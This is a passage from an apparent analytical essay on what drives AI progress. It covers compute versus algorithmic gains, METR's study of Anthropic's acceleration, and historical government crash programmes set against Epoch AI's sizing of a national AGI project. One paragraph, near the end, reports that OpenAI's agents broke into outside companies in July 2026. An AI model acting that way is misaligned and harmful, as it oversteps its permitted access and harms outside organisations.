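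The other innovation that depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model found that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Following the older rule wastes more compute as runs become larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the newer rule improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. This assumes that developers followed each rule in turn, which is unclear for many models.

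These two innovations, together with a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations account for 88% of that total. At the scale of the small experiments, the total gain since 2012 might be only about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

The 88% is a share of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and it relies on extending the curves to runs tens of thousands of times larger than any they performed. The two exponents differ by only 0.026. If that gap were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be between 485-fold and 35,860-fold with the curves held fixed at a scale within the experiments, or between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold if the curves could shift there too. The narrower range is fairer, because the wider one changes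 predictions at scales where they have measurements. The two innovations account for most of the gain either way.

The curves fit the experimental results closely, so a more likely source of error is that the LSTMs could have scaled better with different settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. Their experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence of how large that advantage became.

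### When better algorithms need more compute

If their extrapolation is roughly right, the residual method can show algorithmic progress in years when nobody invents anything. The transformer has existed since 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because developers kept training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of the model works on each word. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

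Cunningham and colleagues accept that this makes the simple formula wrong. They offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of the two numbers, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

| Situation | A | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ten times better algorithms | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ten times more compute | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
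| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In this example, better algorithms alone don't raise capability, but once they exist, ten times the compute raises it a hundredfold. The residual method would attribute a factor of ten to compute and a factor of ten to algorithms, although only compute changed after the algorithms arrived. Spending can therefore cause some of the progress that the method attributes to algorithms, so the two explanations partly overlap.

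A surge in spending would raise capability more if good algorithms already existed and needed only more compute. Capability would then depend only on training compute, and a run ten times the normal size would reach the level that normal growth in compute would reach 17 months later. The standard calculation gives a lead of about ten months.

Frontier developers are probably not in this position now. They already use transformers, and the Llama comparisons measure how much transformers gain from extra compute. These comparisons imply a lead of about eight months, an estimate that doesn't depend on how past progress is divided between compute and algorithms. A surge would produce a larger lead only if it made some new method worthwhile. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might perform worse than existing ones in small tests but better at a larger scale. Finding these would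 take expensive experiments, so a large rise in R&D compute might uncover one. The transformer isn't an example, because it was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest tests.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why recent algorithms work best at large scale. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so their researchers looked for methods that would use it well and had little reason to look for ones that suit small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that people invent what current conditions reward. If compute stopped growing, researchers might try to make small runs more efficient, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

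Progress at a fixed, modest level of performance gives this explanation some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. GPT-2 was much larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments but tiny by current standards. Algorithms can evidently improve quickly without ever-larger training runs.

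If useful algorithms inherently need large scale, a company that stops expanding its training runs will also stop making most of its algorithmic progress. If researchers have instead focused on large-scale algorithms because the funding was there, progress would slow for a while and then recover as they changed direction. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because compute at the frontier has grown throughout the period.

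### Compute for experiments

In the residual method, T includes only the compute that trained the released model, so improvements found through experiments appear in A. Suppose a company triples its R&D compute, keeps the compute for its final training run the same and finds a method that improves its next model. The residual method would count the whole gain as algorithmic, even though the company spent money to find the method.

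A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes a broader version of this argument. Researchers sometimes run old software on new computers and new software on old ones to see which has improved more. In one such test, described by Ho and colleagues (2024), modern programs for solving logic problems did about as well on hardware from 1999 as early programs did on modern machines. The commenter argues that such tests don't show what caused the software to improve. If computation had stayed expensive, people would not have run most of the trial and error that led to the new software. This is plausible, but the commenter doesn't estimate how much progress would have been lost.

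To measure how much spending raises capability through research, outsiders would need to know how R&D compute has grown and what companies used it for. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running models as research assistants, though the amount may be changing quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

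The evidence on scale is also out of date. Gundlach and colleagues' study covers only pre-training and stops at innovations from 2023, before companies expanded RL. Ho, Denain and colleagues include newer models, but they had too few models at widely different levels of compute to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. Nobody has yet shown whether RL methods follow the same pattern as the transformer.

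Companies could test this by training models with old and new methods at several sizes. Outsiders have mostly had to work from released models, although METR has tried to separate the causes of recent progress at Anthropic.

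## An outside assessment inside Anthropic, and rival explanations

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company was improving its models faster, and whether its own AI was the cause. They reported on 5 November that for a year Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup. Two other explanations would give spending a larger role. Anthropic may have greatly increased its R&D compute, or it may have expanded RL about a year later than OpenAI did.

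### Access and redactions

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at two and a half full-time equivalents. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pre-training and RL had become, training compute in many areas, headcount, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

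METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how it fit together. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, especially about causes.

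### How much faster

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a year puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend (0.5 to 1.8 years across the interval).

The interval covers only the statistical error in one analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Drawing also on the interviews and the redacted data, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR offers it as a judgement.

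When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which would be a lead of less than five months after a year. METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, and their high scores would then make Anthropic's real gain look smaller than it is.

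METR also lists reasons its assessment could be wrong in either direction. The AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

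### What METR ruled out

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Training compute either kept growing at its old rate or sped up too little to explain the change. If it grew fivefold a year both before and after October 2025, it would have contributed the same amount of progress per year in both periods, so it couldn't explain why the second was faster. It would still matter a great deal. If it supplied about 60% of progress at the old pace, it would supply nearly a third at 1.9 times that pace.

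METR's finding is consistent with faster growth in R&D compute, because a company can triple the number of experiments it runs while its training runs grow at the normal rate. It is also consistent with a change in how training compute is used, since RL can take a larger share of a total that grows steadily.

METR considered compute for experiments mainly as a possible constraint on Anthropic's progress. It saw no evidence that a shortage would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in this conclusion. If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, they would probably run short of compute unless the company adds more. The apparent lack of a shortage is therefore some reason to suspect that R&D compute grew quickly too.

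The team had not expected to find much acceleration. According to METR's text, as translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much acceleration would be surprising because progress has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute. Other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to make up for that. AI assistance could be such an input, but so could R&D compute.

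METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, but calls this very uncertain. The guess is about the pace in October 2026, not the average over the preceding year, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. AI therefore probably accounts for less than 80% of the 0.9-year lead.

### Tadepalli's case for R&D compute

Tadepalli argues that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if AI triples the number of ideas they produce, a company has good reason to triple their compute. If Anthropic did this, he argues, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

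He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and R&D compute to the power 0.45. If AI multiplies labour by u and the company multiplies R&D compute by the same factor, the result is:

u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the rise and compute for 45%. If this split applies to the whole 80% that METR credits to AI, AI itself accounts for 44%, R&D compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

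Under the same formula, software progress would have to be about 3.2 times as fast for models to improve 1.9 times as fast overall without faster growth in training compute. Without any extra R&D compute, AI would have to multiply research labour more than eightfold to achieve this. If R&D compute grows by the same factor as labour, 3.2 times as much of each is enough. The table shows the separate effect of each increase, compared with normal growth in both inputs, if improvements don't become harder to find.

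| Increase above normal | Pace of software progress | Overall pace | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times the labour | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 4 months |
| 3.2 times the R&D compute | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 3 months |
| Both | 3.2 times | 1.9 times | 11 months |

The two separate leads add up to seven months, but both increases together give a lead of eleven, because each makes the other more useful. So any division of the credit is partly a matter of convention. Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. But it does depend on how much compute matters. With exponents of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on compute, the same calculation would give AI 56% of the credit.

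His more doubtful assumption is that R&D compute kept pace with AI assistance, which he infers from Anthropic's incentives. As a rough check, Anthropic's share prospectus shows that its spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But research inputs have normally tripled each year just to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, so R&D compute would have had to grow almost tenfold to reach 3.2 times its normal level. Fivefold growth would bring it to only 1.7 times that level, which would explain about a fifth of the speed-up in software progress. If better chips turned the fivefold rise in spending into a sevenfold rise in computing power, compute would explain about a third.

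These shares are rough. The prospectus covers a slightly earlier period than METR's estimate, and if Anthropic's R&D compute had already been growing fivefold a year, its growth did not accelerate. Anthropic's compute could have grown much faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so it could expand by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Todd says its revenue was also growing about tenfold a year, compared with three to four times at OpenAI. The spending figures suggest that Tadepalli is right to count R&D compute as a cause but probably gives it too large a share.

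METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the faster researchers, and it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole effect. To measure what money buys, though, the relevant comparison is a company with the same AI and a smaller budget. On the figures in the table, that company would have progressed 1.4 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

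AI assistance also costs money. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and all of them run on chips. The prospectus counts this use together with training and research. Some of what METR attributes to AI is therefore also an effect of spending. A sudden rise in spending could buy more research labour this way without the wait for new staff, but only once the agents are good enough to do useful research, so we can infer little from this about what a surge would have achieved in 2023.

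### Large-scale RL arriving later at Anthropic

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the timing by looking at each company separately. On this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's doubling came when it began to use RL on a large scale, and Anthropic's may have come from the same change a year later. If so, METR measured the one-off gain from moving money into an underfunded method, and AI assistance may have contributed little.

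METR's finding on training compute doesn't contradict this explanation, and the dates fit fairly well. In September 2025, just before the acceleration METR measured, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments. METR's view that other causes played a large role in late 2025 also fits, though METR doesn't publicly say which causes.

OpenAI's results also support nostalgebraist's view. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and has shown no second speed-up since. Its best ECI score has risen steadily by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI assistance alone had doubled Anthropic's pace, we would expect some sign of a similar speed-up at OpenAI. The comparison has weaknesses, though. It covers only released models, and Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when METR includes its unreleased ones. OpenAI may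 have strong unreleased models too, and it paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic's results fit less well. Its best ECI score rose from 130 in June 2024 to about 150 with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 14 points a year. That is roughly OpenAI's pace over the same period and twice the frontier's pace before 2024, so Anthropic seems to have shared in the first acceleration. Its score then rose by about 12.5 points in six and a half months, to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5. That is 23 points a year, or 1.6 times its earlier rate. On Epoch AI's scale, this looks like a second speed-up rather than a late first one.

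However, much of that second speed-up was catching up. Opus 4.5 was more than four points below the frontier trend and Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on it, so closing the gap accounts for over a third of the gain. Anthropic could have caught up by using RL more effectively, hiring, buying compute or getting help from AI, and the scores don't show which of these it did.

RL is also hard to separate from the other changes that came with reasoning models, which Epoch AI dates to the same few months. Anthropic may have made these changes at different times from OpenAI, so even a company-by-company chart can't isolate RL.

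If the explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should fall once RL's share of training compute stops rising. *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown for the industry in 2026 or 2027. METR's evidence so far is slightly against it. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a one-off gain were fading, including newer models should have lowered the estimate. But the difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error, and Anthropic may still have been raising RL's share in the autumn of 2026.

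### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic reported greater acceleration as 2026 went on, but its statements don't all measure the same thing. It put its overall R&D uplift "well short of" twofold in the system card for Claude Mythos, the technical document that accompanies the model. Thomas Kwa of METR says this uplift figure excludes any increase in compute. He guessed in July that uplift would reach twofold when AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, and Greenblatt's formula gives the same number.

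In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

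| Statement in 2026 | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos system card | "Well short of" 2 | Effect of AI on R&D, leaving out extra compute |
| Public risk report, August | Below 2 | Effect of AI on research |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2 | The same, as a central estimate |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Speed-up at Anthropic |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Acceleration at Anthropic |
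| METR, November | 1.9 | Observed growth in AECI scores, from all causes |

METR's headline figure doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's August statement. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which is less than double. METR objects to how Anthropic's public report described evidence that was already close to the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had crossed that threshold.

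Anthropic published a different kind of measure on 17 September. It said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude does at least large portions of the task in more than 90% of the work and works fully autonomously in none of it.

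These percentages don't translate directly into speed. If the 26% took no human time and people did everything else at the same speed as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from help with the other 74%, and the index doesn't measure how much time that help saves. Researchers may also give Claude work that nobody would have done otherwise, which raises its share but doesn't necessarily speed up progress.

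Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If AI had multiplied all research labour by 12 with no extra compute, Greenblatt's formula would put the overall pace at about 2.2 times what it was before, not far from METR's measurement. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size and how its questions were framed.

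Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day METR published. He agreed with many of its conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, but didn't say whether it would include figures on R&D compute. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

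### Data that would separate the explanations

Faster researchers, more experiments and more RL probably all contributed, since they don't exclude one another. It is more useful to ask how much each added, and each leads to different predictions.

| Evidence | If AI assistance dominates | If R&D compute dominates | If late RL dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute, excluding AI agents | Grows at its earlier rate | Grows faster from 2025 | No particular pattern |
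| RL's share of training compute | No particular pattern | No particular pattern | Rises steeply, then levels off |
| Anthropic's pace in 2027 | Stays high or rises with better models | Falls if R&D compute returns to its old growth rate | Falls once RL's share levels off |
| Progress at other companies | Speeds up where researchers have similar AI | Speeds up where R&D compute surges | Speeds up once at each company |

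The most useful data for judging the effect of spending would be Anthropic's monthly R&D compute since 2023, with experiments separated from the running of AI agents. These figures would show directly whether compute grew as fast as Tadepalli assumes. Figures for each model's RL compute over the same period would test nostalgebraist's explanation just as directly. Anthropic evidently has much of this data already, because METR saw data on RL and on spending on agents.

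If AI assistance and compute rose together, their effects would be hard to separate even with complete records. Anthropic could separate them by running an experiment on similar research teams for a few months, giving some teams more AI assistance, some more compute, some both and some neither. Comparing how much each group reduced the compute needed for a given result would show how much each input adds alone and how much they add together. The teams would have to work on comparable problems, and Anthropic would have to keep discoveries from spreading between them.

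Public reporting may supply part of the answer sooner. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that one of the three measures Anthropic proposed in September tracks how much compute goes to AI R&D. The first figures, for a single week in July, put the share that went to safety work at about 6%. One week of data can't show a growth rate, but Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly.

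## Government crash programmes, past and proposed

A government can raise research spending more abruptly than a company can, because it doesn't have to earn the money back. The United States has done this several times, and a body that advises Congress has proposed doing it again for AGI. The lessons of the earlier programmes for AI depend on how much money each field already had and whether its output rose above trend after the spending increase.

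### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for people who want a national AI project. It led to one of the largest jumps on record. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this about 7,000 years ahead of trend, because the power of a kilogram of explosive had increased only a few-fold since the invention of gunpowder. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

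Nuclear weapons received little attention until shortly before the Manhattan Project. *IV. The Project*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes how slowly the work began. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for early research funding and received only $6,000. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to the President, believed that official slowness delayed the project by at least a year. The full-scale effort began in December 1941. At its peak, it took 0.4% of GDP, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI.

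AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons to physics, not to the enormous sum spent just before it. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no budget could have extracted that energy from TNT. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the spending came just before the jump because people could see the jump coming. By one estimate, 90% of the money went on building factories and making the nuclear material. A bomb needs a minimum amount of that material to explode, so a small yearly budget would not have produced small bombs along the way.

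Money did affect when the bomb arrived. If Szilard was right, more funding in 1939 would have brought it forward by a year or more, a useful lead but far short of 7,000 years. AI developers face no comparable threshold, because training runs of every size produce a useful model and larger runs work on the same principle as smaller ones. A surge in AI spending could produce a jump like that of 1945 only if researchers already knew of an unused method as far ahead of current ones as fission was ahead of TNT.

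Even the atomic bomb was not clearly a jump in value for money. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The comparison favours TNT, since its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, estimates that nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and a tenth as much by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs. A buyer who cared only about cost would have seen fast progress over several years rather than a sudden jump in 1945.

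### Apollo

The Apollo programme is a better example of what money can do without a new physical principle. NASA's budget peaked in the 1960s at 0.8% of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's share. Rocketry was already an active field. Both superpowers had been building long-range missiles, and the first American astronauts flew on converted ones. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, add that the Soviet satellite Sputnik had already prompted a huge rise in federal research spending. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, and astronauts landed in 1969.

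Apollo shows that a rich government can reach a difficult engineering goal years before anyone would have paid for it commercially. It is hard to say how many years ahead of trend the first crewed Moon landing was, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. Apollo's engineers also knew what their rocket had to lift and where it had to go, but nobody has a comparable specification for AGI. The landings stopped in 1972, after funding had fallen.

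Both programmes are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. The War on Cancer, which Freeman and Van Reenen mention as another burst of spending on a national goal, didn't produce a general cure.

### Doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health

The closest precedent for a spending surge in an already large field comes from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main funder of basic biological research in the United States. Between 1998 and 2003, the government raised the NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion.

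After inflation, this was an increase of 76%, compared with 40% over the previous decade. At the earlier rate, the same rise would have taken almost 17 years, so by 2003 the budget was nearly 12 years ahead of trend. Before inflation, growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a projection that the real budget would be 13.4% below its 2004 peak by 2009, which would have left it only about a year and a half ahead of the old trend.

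Scientific output shows no clear jump. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine didn't gain a larger share of American science papers either, although they received a larger share of the money. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists.

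The money may still have achieved something. Papers differ greatly in importance, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the doubling. Scientists who just missed a grant may have found money elsewhere, which would hide part of the effect of funding. Most scientists thought the doubling had significantly sped up biomedical research. Still, an effect anywhere near as large as the budget increase should have been easy to see. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect a slower rise in spending would have produced more science.

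Their figures for R01 grants, the main NIH grants to individual scientists and their teams, help explain the weak result.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget | $14 billion | $27 billion | about $28 billion |
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |
| Success rate of first-time applicants | 23% | 21% | 15% |

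The number of awards rose by only 18% while the budget nearly doubled, and three years later the number of awards was below its 1998 level. Grants had become more expensive, with the average award for a new project rising from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012) attributes this partly to the higher cost of equipment and supplies, and partly to more scientists holding posts in which they had to draw their salaries from grants. Research costs in general also rose faster than consumer prices, so the real increase in the budget was 66% when measured with the price index for biomedical research, compared with 76% when measured with consumer prices.

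When money became scarce, scientists applied for it more often to improve their chances, which left them less time for research. The success rate of first submissions for new projects fell from 17% in 2003 to 8% in 2006.

The surge also attracted junior researchers much faster than it created permanent jobs. The number of postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) rose quickly, and much of the increase came from abroad. The number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) describes the result as a glut of newly trained people competing for a shrinking number of jobs.

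Freeman and Van Reenen explain the slump with a standard model of investment:

scientists this year = newcomers + (1 − share who leave) × scientists last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and loses 5% of them each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 100 scientists a year for five years, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, at 1,500 scientists, it needs only 75 a year. More than half of the places for newcomers disappear even though the total number of scientists has not fallen. In the NIH's case, the budget also fell in real terms.

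They also assume that the disruption from expanding grows faster than the expansion itself. If disruption grows with the square of the number of laboratories opened each year, opening five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes five in total. The best policy in their model is therefore a slow and steady rise.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because biomedical research depends heavily on people, who take years to train, while an AI developer can spend most of a new budget on chips. Developers also know roughly how much a larger training run will improve a model, whereas biologists have no such rule for larger budgets. The NIH case is therefore better evidence about R&D spending than about larger final training runs. It suggests that higher costs, larger projects and competition for funds can absorb a sudden increase in research money,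 even when it goes to capable researchers. The NIH budget also grew more slowly than AI spending, at about 14% a year before adjusting for inflation, while hyperscaler capex has grown about 70% a year since 2023.

### Proposals for a national AGI project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to study relations with China, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. It wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority and Congress to let the government sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies (*U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*,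 2024). At least part of the plan was therefore to fund existing companies rather than a new state laboratory.

A few months earlier, Aschenbrenner had similarly forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading developers would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalisation.

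His main evidence that governments can move this fast is the pandemic. In early 2020, American officials went from playing down the virus to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. But most of that money went to people and businesses that could spend it at once, whereas a government that wants a data centre has to wait while it is built. The atomic bomb took more than three and a half years from the start of the full-scale effort.

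Aschenbrenner also wants a project more for security and control than for speed. He would have the government vet researchers strictly, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. Such rules could make recruitment harder. The NIH found many of its extra researchers abroad, whereas the National Security Agency and some defence laboratories hire only American citizens for critical research, as Freeman and Van Reenen note. A secret AGI project with a similar citizenship rule would exclude some of the people who now work on frontier models.

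Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration of AI's power, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, to help persuade the government to start a crash programme. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers then signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, and the developers later agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. So far, the break-ins have led to more oversight and not to a crash programme, although most of the period Aschenbrenner named is still to come.

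### Epoch AI's calculation

Neither the commission's proposal nor Aschenbrenner's forecast shows how much faster AI would improve. Berg and Ho tried to estimate the largest training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would pool private companies' computing resources and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. In 2025, those shares equalled $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

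They took the higher figure and assumed three years of spending. An Nvidia H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, and they expected each later year's chips to provide 30% more per dollar. The table follows their calculation.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three years at $244 billion, adjusted for better chips each year | Worth $974 billion at 2025 chip prices |
| Keep 80% for hardware | $779 billion |
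| Convert to computing speed | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Run for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Allow for chips reaching only 40% of their theoretical speed | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Double the speed by calculating with less precise numbers | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Berg and Ho checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales. American companies already had AI hardware worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and on the existing trend they would add about $230 billion a year. That would give the country the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two estimates. It is about 500 times the compute used for the largest model of early 2025, and they estimate that a training run of that size would come about two years ahead of schedule.

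The second estimate doesn't include any extra chips. Even at Apollo's share of GDP, the project would need only about as many chips as American companies were going to buy anyway. Most of the lead comes from pooling the chips in one project and using them for a single run. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which accounts for about one year of the lead. The other year presumably comes from giving one run a much larger share of the chips than companies do. Those chips would not be available for experiments or customers during the 100-day run.

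The two-year figure also depends on how fast training compute is assumed to grow without the project. Berg and Ho compare their result with an earlier Epoch AI forecast of fourfold annual growth, but Epoch AI now estimates fivefold growth. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029 without the project, so the project would be about a year and a quarter ahead. After allowing for normal algorithmic progress, its lead in capability would be about nine months, unless it also speeds up research.

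Berg and Ho think electricity would not be a serious obstacle. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct equipment and power to the project under the Defense Production Act, which officials used more than 100 times during the pandemic. It could also expand one of two large planned sites, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, using 2% to 6% of the state's generating capacity.

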